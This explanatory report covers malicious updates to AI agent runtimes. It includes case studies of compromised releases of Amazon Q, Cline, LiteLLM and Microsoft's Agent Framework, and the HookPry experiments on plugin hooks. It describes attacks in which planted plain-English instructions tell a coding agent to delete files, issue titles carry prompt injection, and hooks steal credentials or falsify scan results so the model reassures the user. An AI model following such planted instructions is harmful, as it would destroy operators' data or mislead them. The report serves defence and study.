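# Malicious updates to AI agents through trusted update channels

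## What is an AI agent runtime, and how is it updated?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out itself by running commands, editing files or calling other services. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent also keeps state from one turn to the next, whereas a bare language model takes one input and returns one output. Like other software, agents need regular updates, many of which install automatically in the background.

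A malicious update is a harmful change delivered through the normal update channel. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) receives it from the expected publisher, under the expected name, and usually has no reason to suspect it. All software is vulnerable to this, but agents are more so because much of their behaviour depends on things other than code: learned numbers, written instructions, and notes the agent has made for itself.

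### The parts of a coding agent

In this section's example, forty programmers at an invented company use a coding agent. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent reads the company's code, edits some files, runs the tests and proposes a change for review. The agent does most of its reasoning with a large model that it reaches over the internet, hosted by a vendor. A smaller model, downloaded by the company and run on its own server, handles code that must not leave the building. The example otherwise follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic documents the agent's update behaviour in detail.

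An agent runtime is everything that runs when an AI agent works. Its core is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes, and a chat template arranges instructions, user messages and tool results into a single sequence in the model's input format. Serving software loads the weights onto hardware and answers requests.

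The harness is the program around the model that gives it context, carries out its tool calls and stores its state. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the harness as all the machinery that turns a model's output into action, which makes it broader than any single tool, prompt or memory module. Plugins extend the harness. In Claude Code, a plugin can bundle skills (packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts), connections to tool servers (which offer the agent actions such as searching an issue tracker) and lifecycle hooks (settings that make the harness run a command when a certain event occurs). The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Remote settings let an administrator configure every programmer's copy of the harness at once, and memory holds notes the agent has saved for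 later sessions.

In the table, an operator "pulls" a change by asking for it, and a vendor "pushes" one that arrives without a request.

| Part | Publisher | How a change arrives | How often | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosted model | Model vendor | Vendor offers a new model name, or points an old alias at a new model | At each model release | The name in the request; at some vendors, advance notice |
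| Weights, downloaded model | Model developer, through a registry | Operator pulls | When someone downloads again | The download, and its exact revision if someone recorded it |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Same as the weights | With the weights, or as a separate correction | Irregularly | Small files beside downloaded weights; nothing for a hosted model |
| Serving software | Vendor, or an open-source project for the company's own server | Vendor changes its servers; operator pulls its own copy | Irregularly | Nothing for the hosted model; a version number for its own |
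| Harness | Agent vendor | Vendor pushes, by default | Almost daily | Version number and release notes |
| Plugins and skills | Agent vendor, other companies, individuals | Vendor pushes from official catalogues; operator pulls from others | Irregularly | A notice after the update |
| Tool servers | Service providers | Provider changes a remote server; operator pulls a local one | Irregularly | Often nothing for a remote server |
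| System prompt | Agent vendor, with the operator's additions | Inside a harness release | With harness releases | Little, unless the release notes mention it |
| Remote settings | The operator's own administrators, through the vendor's servers | Administrator pushes | When an administrator edits them | An approval dialog for some changes |
| Memory | None: the agent writes it | The agent saves it while working | In daily use | The stored text, if someone opens it |

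Developers version the parts of such an agent separately because a new skill is far cheaper than a new model, so no single version number describes the whole agent. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an agent that answers viewers' questions in live shopping streams. Its skills, tools, prompts and hooks have versions independent of the weights, so its developers can deploy a new skill without retraining. In *Harness^2* (2026), each of eight harness components is a file, and the components differ in when they reach the model. The system prompt and long-term memory enter every call, but a skill enters only when the agent invokes it. A harmful line in a skill may therefore go unused for weeks, while the same line in the system prompt would affect every task from the start.

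The harness changes fastest. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists Claude Code version 2.1.113 on April 17, 2026 and version 2.1.114 the next day. By late 2026, Anthropic's documentation referred to version 2.1.314, an average of close to one version number a day. At that rate, a company of forty programmers will not read the code of each version.

Models offered for download also change, though the changes don't affect copies that operators already have. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted about 1.28 million file changes across 52,227 language-model repositories on Hugging Face, a public model registry. Weight files made up 41% of the changes, data and configuration files 34%, and code only 1%, so a reviewer who read only code would have missed nearly all of them.

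The vendor's defaults determine what the operator sees of a plugin update. Before a user first installs a plugin, Anthropic lists the skills, hooks and tool servers it will add. After that, plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces update automatically by default, and the user gets a notice once the new files are in place. Plugins from third-party marketplaces update automatically only if someone turns this on. Auggie, a rival coding agent from Augment Code, updates all installed marketplaces by default. Skills also spread through public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh, where anyone can browse third-party skills and add them to a runtime (*MalSkills*, 2026).

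Claude Code fetches remote settings at startup and every hour. These settings can contain hooks and environment variables as well as preferences. Because hooks run commands, Claude Code shows users an approval dialog before they take effect, but only in interactive sessions, so the dialog doesn't appear when an agent runs unattended.

### The steps of an update

A new version of any part goes through the same six steps, each of which relies on trust in something different. The publisher builds and publishes it. The operator's machine then resolves a name to a version, checks the files, installs them and activates them.

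Building turns source material into a release. For a harness this means compiling a program, for a model it means training and converting weights, and for a skill it may just mean saving a text file. The operator trusts the developers, their computers and every component that went into the build. Publishing puts the release on a server or registry. Here the operator trusts that only authorized people hold the account or key needed to upload. A registry generally cannot distinguish a maintainer from someone using the maintainer's stolen credentials.

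In the resolving step, the operator's machine requests a name, such as "latest" or "stable", and another system determines exactly which files that name refers to. For Claude Code, Anthropic offers a "latest" channel, which is the default, and a "stable" channel that typically runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. For models, Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists the newest version on a repository's main branch as the default download. A version label is no safer than a branch, because a publisher or an intruder can move the label to different files. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, therefore flags any model download that does not name a specific commit, which is a saved, unchangeable state of the repository.

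Naming the commit is an example of pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally by its hash, so that new releases do not arrive automatically. Many developers do not pin. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source Python systems that call language models and found that 72 (36%) used a moving alias for the model instead of a fixed version. They checked a sample of 23 of these findings by hand, and 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases their tool missed, so the true share may be higher.

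The updater checks whether the files it received match what the publisher intended to send. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. On its own, a matching hash proves only that two files are the same, so a hash stored on the same server as the download offers little protection against an attacker who can replace both.

A signature closes that gap by proving cryptographically that the holder of a certain key or identity approved an exact set of files. Anthropic combines hashes and signatures for Claude Code. Each release has a list of hashes, one for each platform's program file, and since version 2.1.89 Anthropic has signed the list, so one valid signature covers every file on it.

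Provenance is a record of where a release came from and how its publisher made it, which neither a hash nor a signature shows. It often takes the form of an attestation, a signed statement from, for example, a build service that it produced specific files from a specific version of the source code.

Installation writes the files to disk and may run some of them. Many packages include an install script for legitimate reasons. For example, the version of Claude Code that users install through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, uses one to link the program into place. Any code that runs during installation has the privileges of the user who installed it. Anthropic warns that plugins and marketplaces "can execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges" and that it cannot verify that plugins work as intended.

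Activation, when the new version starts running, may come later than installation. Claude Code downloads and installs its own updates in the background but uses them only from the next start, and a running session keeps the plugins it loaded at launch until the user reloads them. OpenClaw, another agent harness, has a more elaborate process. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, its updater is off by default. Once an operator enables it, an update waits for active work to finish, counts down for one minute, and goes ahead after fifteen minutes even if work remains. The updater then restarts the system and checks that it runs, but a competent attacker's version would also pass this check. Because activation can come after installation, the version on disk can differ from the running version, which matters to anyone trying to establish when a harmful change took effect.

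### A file on disk and a model behind a name

The invented company can check its downloaded model more thoroughly than its hosted one. The downloaded model is a set of files, so the company can compute their hashes, keep copies and test them for as long as it likes. It can also be sure that next month's weights will be the same as today's, provided nobody with access to the server has replaced them. With the hosted model, the company sees only a name and the answers it receives. Building, checking and installation all happen on the vendor's machines, so the company has to trust what the vendor says is running there.

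Providers differ in how firmly they promise that the model behind a given name will stay the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, and that an updated model gets a new ID. This promise does not cover the shorter aliases for some older models, which move to the most recent snapshot. It also does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's predictions), and changes to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it replaces the model behind its "latest" names at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

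An update to the harness can also change which model a name refers to. Claude Code accepts short names such as "opus", and Anthropic explains that older versions of the program resolve these to older models. Updating the program can therefore change the model even if the operator hasn't changed any model setting.

Mistakes at Anthropic in spring 2026 suggest how hard such changes are to notice. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief, which a broader evaluation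 later found had lowered performance by 3%. At first, the company could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and the company took more than a week to find its cause.

The episode is a fairly easy test because nobody intended harm, whereas a careful attacker would presumably avoid making the agent worse at its job. The vendor still needed weeks, even with the source code, the release history and thousands of irritated users. An operator would have had only the irritation to go on, without the source code or release history.

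### What counts as a malicious update

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the threat precisely for plugins. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, waits until people have installed it, and later releases a harmful version under the same identity. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine, exploits no programming error and plants no text for the model to read. The same pattern fits other parts of the runtime and other attackers: someone who has stolen a maintainer's password, a maintainer who sells the project, or an employee of the vendor. In every case the change arrives through the normal update channel, under the expected name or from the expected publisher.

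Look-alike packages are a different problem, in which the victim installs the wrong package because its name or description resembles the right one. Agents have introduced a variant that *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls hallucination squatting. Models tend to invent the same plausible names for packages that do not exist, and attackers register those names in advance. Carefully checking the name and publisher is a good defence against look-alikes, but it does not stop a malicious update, because both are correct.

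The other related attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent reads while working. Yang and colleagues describe such material as part of a dynamic supply chain, which the agent assembles as it works. They contrast this with the static supply chain of traditional software, where the operator declares the components in advance and they come from a "verified vendor". A malicious update belongs mostly to the static kind, but a release from a verified vendor can still be unsafe.

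Malicious updates and prompt injection overlap in some cases. A skill is mostly text, so a harmful skill update affects the model much as an injected instruction would. But a skill update has a publisher and a version, and it returns in every session that uses the skill. Injected text normally disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves it to memory, it can persist as long as any update, but signatures and pinned versions would not have stopped it because it didn't come through an update channel.

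### Why operators keep updating

An operator could refuse all changes, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks every way of updating the program. But Anthropic tells users who upgrade by hand that new versions bring security fixes, so a program that is never updated keeps any vulnerabilities it already had. An organisation's administrators can also stop operators from staying on an old version by setting a minimum version, below which the program won't start.

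The provider of a hosted model decides when to retire it. Every Anthropic model ID has a retirement schedule. Google has already shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, and it promises only two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model. An agent that depends on a retired model must switch to another or stop working. The invented company can keep using its downloaded model because the file is on its own disk. The software that serves the model still needs fixes, which come through a package registry.

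## How have attackers published through an agent project's own release channel?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, attackers published unauthorised releases through the official channels of four projects that supply parts of agent runtimes. Amazon Q Developer and Cline are coding agents, LiteLLM passes requests from agents to models, and Microsoft's Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents. LiteLLM was attacked twice.

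In every case where investigators have established how the attacker got in, the attack involved a token or key that the project had left where the attacker could get it. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Build systems hold many tokens because software needs permission to publish releases automatically.

### Amazon Q Developer: a change to the source code

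AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes Amazon Q Developer as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is public on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. In July 2025, an outsider used the token to add a malicious change to the repository, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

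The harmful part of what AWS describes as malicious code was a plain-English instruction to the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent could already run commands with the user's permissions, so the attacker did not have to write a program to find and delete the files and resources.

A syntax error in the surrounding code stopped the addition from running, and AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems. This was lucky, since nothing in AWS's account suggests that anything would have stopped a correctly written version before it reached users. Checking that the release came from the official repository would not have helped, because it did come from there.

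AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using any installed copies of 1.84.0, including modified ones, because they still contained the malicious code. AWS has not published how many times the version was installed, how long it was available or who first noticed the problem. The case is good evidence that this route works, but it gives little indication of how far such a release spreads.

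### Cline: a publishing token that still worked

On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to upload version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program directly to npm, without changing Cline's source code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the token was exposed through an AI agent that the company used for its own housekeeping.

In December 2025, Cline set up an automatic job in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read and sorted every new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the model could run commands, so an outsider could attempt a prompt injection through an issue's title. The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (files kept to speed up later jobs) with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who tampered with the cache could run code inside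 the release job, which had access to the publishing tokens.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline did not address it until Khan made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the job within thirty minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although a management page showed no active tokens, and someone used it eight days later. Cline gives more detail about how an attacker could have stolen the token than about the theft itself. But it credits Khan with finding signs of a break-in in the nightly release jobs, which makes the link to the issue-sorting agent likely.

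Version 2.3.0 of Cline's npm package differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script, which installed the OpenClaw harness on the user's machine. *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the timeline. The attacker uploaded the version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after the upload. Users downloaded 2.3.0 roughly 4,000 times. Cline itself gives no download count and doesn't explain how it discovered the release.

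The OSV entry rates the severity as low, and Cline calls the payload benign. Both descriptions fit the outcome, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. But the upload had the privileges of an install script, so it could have stolen passwords from every machine that installed it. The people who received OpenClaw also got a second agent harness that they had not asked for and might not notice, with its own plugins and update channel.

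Cline's two editor extensions were not compromised, because the company had correctly replaced the tokens for one and kept the credentials for the other in a separate repository. After the attack, Cline compared its releases since December 21 with the source code and build records and found no other unauthorised version.

### LiteLLM in March 2026: a compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software call models from many vendors through one interface. Some agent frameworks and tool servers depend on it, so an operator can install it without choosing to. It is an attractive target because an operator who runs it as a gateway gives it the keys for every model vendor the organisation pays.

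The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed three weaknesses in their build system. They had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the system ran a malicious update of it. All the build steps shared one environment. The credentials for publishing releases were stored there as fixed values, so Trivy could read them although it didn't need them.

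On March 24, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran the program whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. Operators who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made package of LiteLLM and everything it needs, were not affected because the image fixed its dependencies to specific versions.

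Users raised the alarm, sending PyPI 13 reports in all. PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package, which blocks further downloads, another 1 hour 12 minutes later, for a total of 2 hours 32 minutes with rounding. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the attackers tried to suppress at least one warning by using a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the attack. Investigators later linked the campaign to the hacking group TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two alleged members.

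During those two and a half hours, PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. From this it estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned. The estimate compares the downloads of the bad versions with the number of installs that would normally take place in the same time:

- Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is about 1,700 installs a minute.
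- In 152 minutes, the expected number of installs is 1,700 × 152, or about 258,000.
- Dividing 119,000 by 258,000 gives 46%.

With 15 million weekly installs the share would be 53%, and with 20 million it would be 39%. An install pinned to an older version would not have fetched the new ones, so the downloads of the new versions must have come from installs set to fetch the latest. The estimate assumes that installs were as frequent during the attack as in an average part of the week, but the attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when automated builds are probably more frequent. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end implies that a very large number of systems took new code from this project as soon as it appeared.

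One organisation's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, so the 119,000 downloads do not represent 119,000 victims. A count of organisations is more useful. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

LiteLLM estimates a much shorter exposure time, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. The download count also supports it. At 1,700 installs a minute, users would have installed LiteLLM about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, counting all versions, but they downloaded the two malicious versions alone 119,000 times. LiteLLM was also more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, warning everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between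 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

### LiteLLM in October 2026: the project's own release system

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments and stronger security checks, and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM said that on October 21 this system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The attacker had gained control of the release process.

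*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when a configuration file in a public repository accidentally exposed the master key to an internal platform on which LiteLLM ran AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and recognized that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it.

On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform, which stored a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. It gave the attacker full control of every repository, and the attacker then stole two engineers' tokens.

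A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the stricter rule would not necessarily have stopped the attack, because someone with the owner's token could have switched it off. They believe the attacker used separate identities to leave a less conspicuous trail.

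Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because colleagues first had to wake the people with access to that registry. The official Docker image, which had been the safe choice in March, carried the malware in October. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, lists several Docker tags that pointed to malicious images, including "latest" and "main-stable".

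Like its predecessor in March, this version stole credentials, but it also left the attacker a way back into the machine. The cloud-security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS logins could access. Criminals use such logins to run models at the victim's expense. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

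Cline and LiteLLM each set up an AI agent for routine development work and mistakenly treated it as separate from the release system, even though it provided a path to the credentials that controlled releases.

### Microsoft Agent Framework: a new maintainer account

The attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework was the shortest of the five, and how the attacker gained access remains unexplained. On November 17, 2026, at 20:35 UTC, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 of the agent-framework package to PyPI. The security company SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later. KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), citing StepSecurity, another security company, reports that PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. At 21:08, the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2. SafeDep flagged it after 4 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:16.

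The two versions were therefore available for about 31 and 8 minutes. Other accounts give slightly longer times. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, for example, puts the whole episode at about 45 minutes. The quarantine blocked the first set of files but did not revoke the attacker's publishing access, so PyPI had to act again within minutes.

The attacker's right to publish most likely came from an extra maintainer account. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that PyPI listed two maintainers for the package, Microsoft and an account created on the day of the attack. PyPI does not publish who uploaded a file, so the timing is only circumstantial evidence, though strong. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, adds that version 1.26.1 had no matching release in Microsoft's source repository and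 lacked the source archive that normally accompanies a release. Both suggest that someone uploaded it directly, outside Microsoft's usual process.

The new account could also publish to five related packages, four of which install together with agent-framework. It still had this access on November 18. The standard advice was to pin agent-framework to 1.26.0, the last clean version, but that version accepts newer releases of the four packages. A fresh install would therefore have picked up a malicious update to any of them. When SafeDep checked, none of the five had had a new release since the account appeared. To protect against this route, an operator also has to pin a package's dependencies.

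Whenever Python started, both malicious versions ran a program that stole credentials, focusing on automated build systems and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Version 1.26.2 also looked for access tokens from GitHub's build service. Its file names were new, so a search for the first version's files would have missed it. Applications built on the framework kept working normally, as KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes, so users had no malfunction to report. Automated scanning of new uploads found both releases much faster than users had found the malicious LiteLLM releases in March.

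Nobody has published a count of the installations, but it was probably small. Read gives about 41,000 downloads a week, which would mean about 160 downloads of any version in the 39 minutes when a malicious one was available. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free public web service, and Read's team confirmed that it captured at most 50 transmissions. A single transmission could still contain working credentials for an organisation's cloud systems.

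Microsoft published its fullest statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, eight days after the attack. In it, Taylor (2026) confirmed that the uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was in the published packages, not the source repository. Taylor told anyone who had installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean copy. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution and had no date for restoring it. Taylor did not say how the attacker gained publishing access.

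### Exposure times and payloads

| Release | Way in | What it contained | Time available | Downloads | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 (July 2025) | GitHub token with excessive permissions | Written instruction to delete files and cloud resources, which never ran | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Cline 2.3.0 (February 2026) | Stolen npm token that Cline had failed to revoke | Install script that added OpenClaw | About 8 hours | About 4,000 | Not published |
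| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March 2026) | Publishing credentials stolen through a security scanner | Program that stole credentials | 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min (LiteLLM) | Over 119,000 | User report after 1 h 19 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October 2026) | Unrevoked key to an agent platform, then GitHub tokens | Program that stole credentials and left the attacker a way back in | 1 h 43 min on PyPI; 2 h 40 min as Docker images | About 49,000 | LiteLLM aware after about 1 h 20 min |
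| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 (November 2026) | Probably a new maintainer account; origin unknown | Program that stole credentials | 31 min and 8 min | Unknown | SafeDep after 22 min and 4 min |

The length of time a malicious release stays available is, by itself, a poor guide to how much harm it does. Cline's bad release was available longest and did the least damage among those that ran. The March versions of LiteLLM were available for less than a third of that time, yet users downloaded them about thirty times as often. The popularity of the package and the number of operators who install new versions automatically matter at least as much as the speed of the response.

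Removing a release also does not undo the theft of credentials, which was the purpose of three of the five attacks. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from users of one package and use them to release malicious versions of others. The March attack on LiteLLM fit this pattern, because the attackers had gained access through Trivy. In May 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center relayed reports that credentials stolen in an attack on TanStack, a JavaScript project, had led to a malicious editor extension a week later. An attacker who compromises an agent developer's machine can therefore use credentials stolen from it to publish a malicious release of the agent.

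None of the five attacks changed a model's weights. The payloads were ordinary code, an install script and, in the Amazon Q attack, English text. The attackers may not have needed anything subtler, since they can benefit from stolen credentials within hours, as they nearly did in October.

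## How can an update to a plugin or skill take over an agent?

The author of a plugin or skill already has the publishing rights that the attackers in the previous section had to obtain. The author can release a harmless first version, then an update that runs new commands or gives the model new instructions. Many harnesses and registries trust a plugin or skill by name, so any approval given to the first version also applies to the update.

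Few checks stop a malicious update. According to Red Hat (2026), Claude Code's plugin marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). Anyone who installs a plugin therefore has to trust its developer's whole release process. Anthropic says a marketplace's owner can update it just by pushing changes to a repository.

### Hooks, skills and tool descriptions

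A harmful update can act through a lifecycle hook, a skill or a tool description. The harness runs a hook's command automatically, for example at the start of a session or just before a tool call. The model doesn't choose the command, and its context may contain no record that the command ran, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against this.

Li and colleagues give two examples. In one, a plugin advertised as a security auditor has a hook that runs before a tool call and copies passwords and keys to a file, while the user receives a normal audit report. In the other, a code-checking tool finds serious flaws, but a hook that runs after the tool rewrites its output to show none, so the model tells the user that the code is safe.

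A skill works through the model, which reads the skill's text and follows it roughly as it would a user's request. An attacker may therefore need only plain English instructions, as in the Amazon Q attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is logged in to. The model might refuse a harmful step, so the attacker has to make it look like an ordinary part of the task.

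An update can also influence the model through tool descriptions. When an agent connects to a tool server, the server sends a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to decide which tool to call and how. The company that runs a remote server can change these descriptions between sessions without changing any file on the user's machine, and the user has no version to pin.

### The HookPry experiments

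The most detailed study of hooks, by Li and colleagues in September 2026, uses an automated attack program called HookPry. In their threat model, the attacker controls only a plugin's name, description, versions and hook settings. The attacker can't force anyone to install the plugin and can't cause the event that sets off the hook.

The researchers wrote 40 attack cases with ten different goals, including stealing credentials, altering source code and spreading to neighbouring projects. They ran every case on 25 of the 35 possible combinations of seven harnesses and five model backends, making 1,000 runs. The backends were GitHub Copilot and the models GLM-4.7-Flash, Kimi-K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run counted as a success only if an independent check found the full intended effect on the test machine.

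Of the 1,000 runs, 770 succeeded (77.0%), 34 succeeded partly and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked an attack.

| Harness | Success rate | Standard deviation between models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 |

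The choice of model mattered little because the harness runs the hook, so switching to a more cautious model would give an operator little protection. On Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the attack's success rate was the same with every model. The rate varied most on OpenHarness, from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in how the models use tools. If a hook is triggered by a certain tool call and the model never makes that call, the hook never runs.

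The attack's goal mattered more. Averaged across harnesses, attempts to gain extra privileges or use the victim's computing power succeeded about 93% of the time, because they need only abilities that hooks usually have. Attempts to give the attacker interactive control over the network succeeded 42% of the time, and attempts to remain on the machine succeeded 55% of the time. Restrictions on network and file access stopped many of these last two kinds of attack.

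#### Attacks that need the model's cooperation

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared two kinds of attack in Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 50 targets from MCPTox, a published collection of malicious tool descriptions. In the first, a hook carried out the harmful effect itself. In the second, a hook only added the malicious description to the model's input, and the model decided whether to call a harmful tool.

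The direct attack succeeded on 46 of the 50 targets (92%) and the persuasive one on 28 (56%). Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's decision, but their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. In 12 of the persuasive attack's 22 failures, the hook never started, so the model never saw the malicious text. In the 38 runs where the hook started, the attack succeeded 28 times (74%). The model's judgment therefore stopped the attack less often than the 56% figure implies, at least for this one model.

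#### Removing inherited permission

Li and colleagues also considered a harness that does not let a new hook inherit the permission of a plugin the user already trusts. The attack's success rate would fall from 92% to zero, because a hook that is not loaded can't do anything. This result follows from the design and was not measured in test runs, but it confirms that the attack depends on inherited permission. The researchers did not test how many users would grant the permission if prompted.

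#### What scanners found

To test scanners, the researchers prepared 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones with matching hooks. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner they set up with five general rules, found 19. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules they wrote specifically for hooks, found 20.

Together the three tools found 21 of the 40 malicious plugins, so Semgrep and HookPolicy must have found mostly the same ones, and an operator would gain little from running both. None of the tools raised a false alarm, but the harmless plugins were simple and artificial, so real plugins might well cause some. The researchers did not test specialised commercial scanners or tools that run a plugin and watch what it does.

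#### Limits of the study

The 77% success rate applies once a victim has installed the plugin and accepted the update. Each of the 1,000 runs started with the harness loading the malicious hook, so none tested the update itself. Li and colleagues demonstrated that step in Claude Code, where an update to a trusted test plugin added three hooks and the harness loaded them without asking about each one. They did not measure how many people would install such a plugin or accept its update. All the files and credentials in the experiments were artificial, and the tests covered only some of the operating systems, company security policies and network conditions that an attacker might encounter.

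### Malicious updates outside the laboratory

#### postmark-mcp

The first known malicious update to a published tool server came in September 2025. The package, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through the Postmark service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions did only what was advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. The tool still reported that each email had gone out normally, so the model had no sign of a problem.

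ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. Koi Security warns that a tool can also be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi Security published its findings on September 25.

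Koi Security guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. The true number could be far lower, because the package was only ten days old and automated systems account for many npm downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi Security asked about it, but this did not stop the copies that people had already installed.

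#### Cloned skills on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a larger campaign in July 2026, in which someone copied the official skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike GitHub organisation. The copies appeared on skills.sh, which the company Vercel runs, on July 5. They were identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

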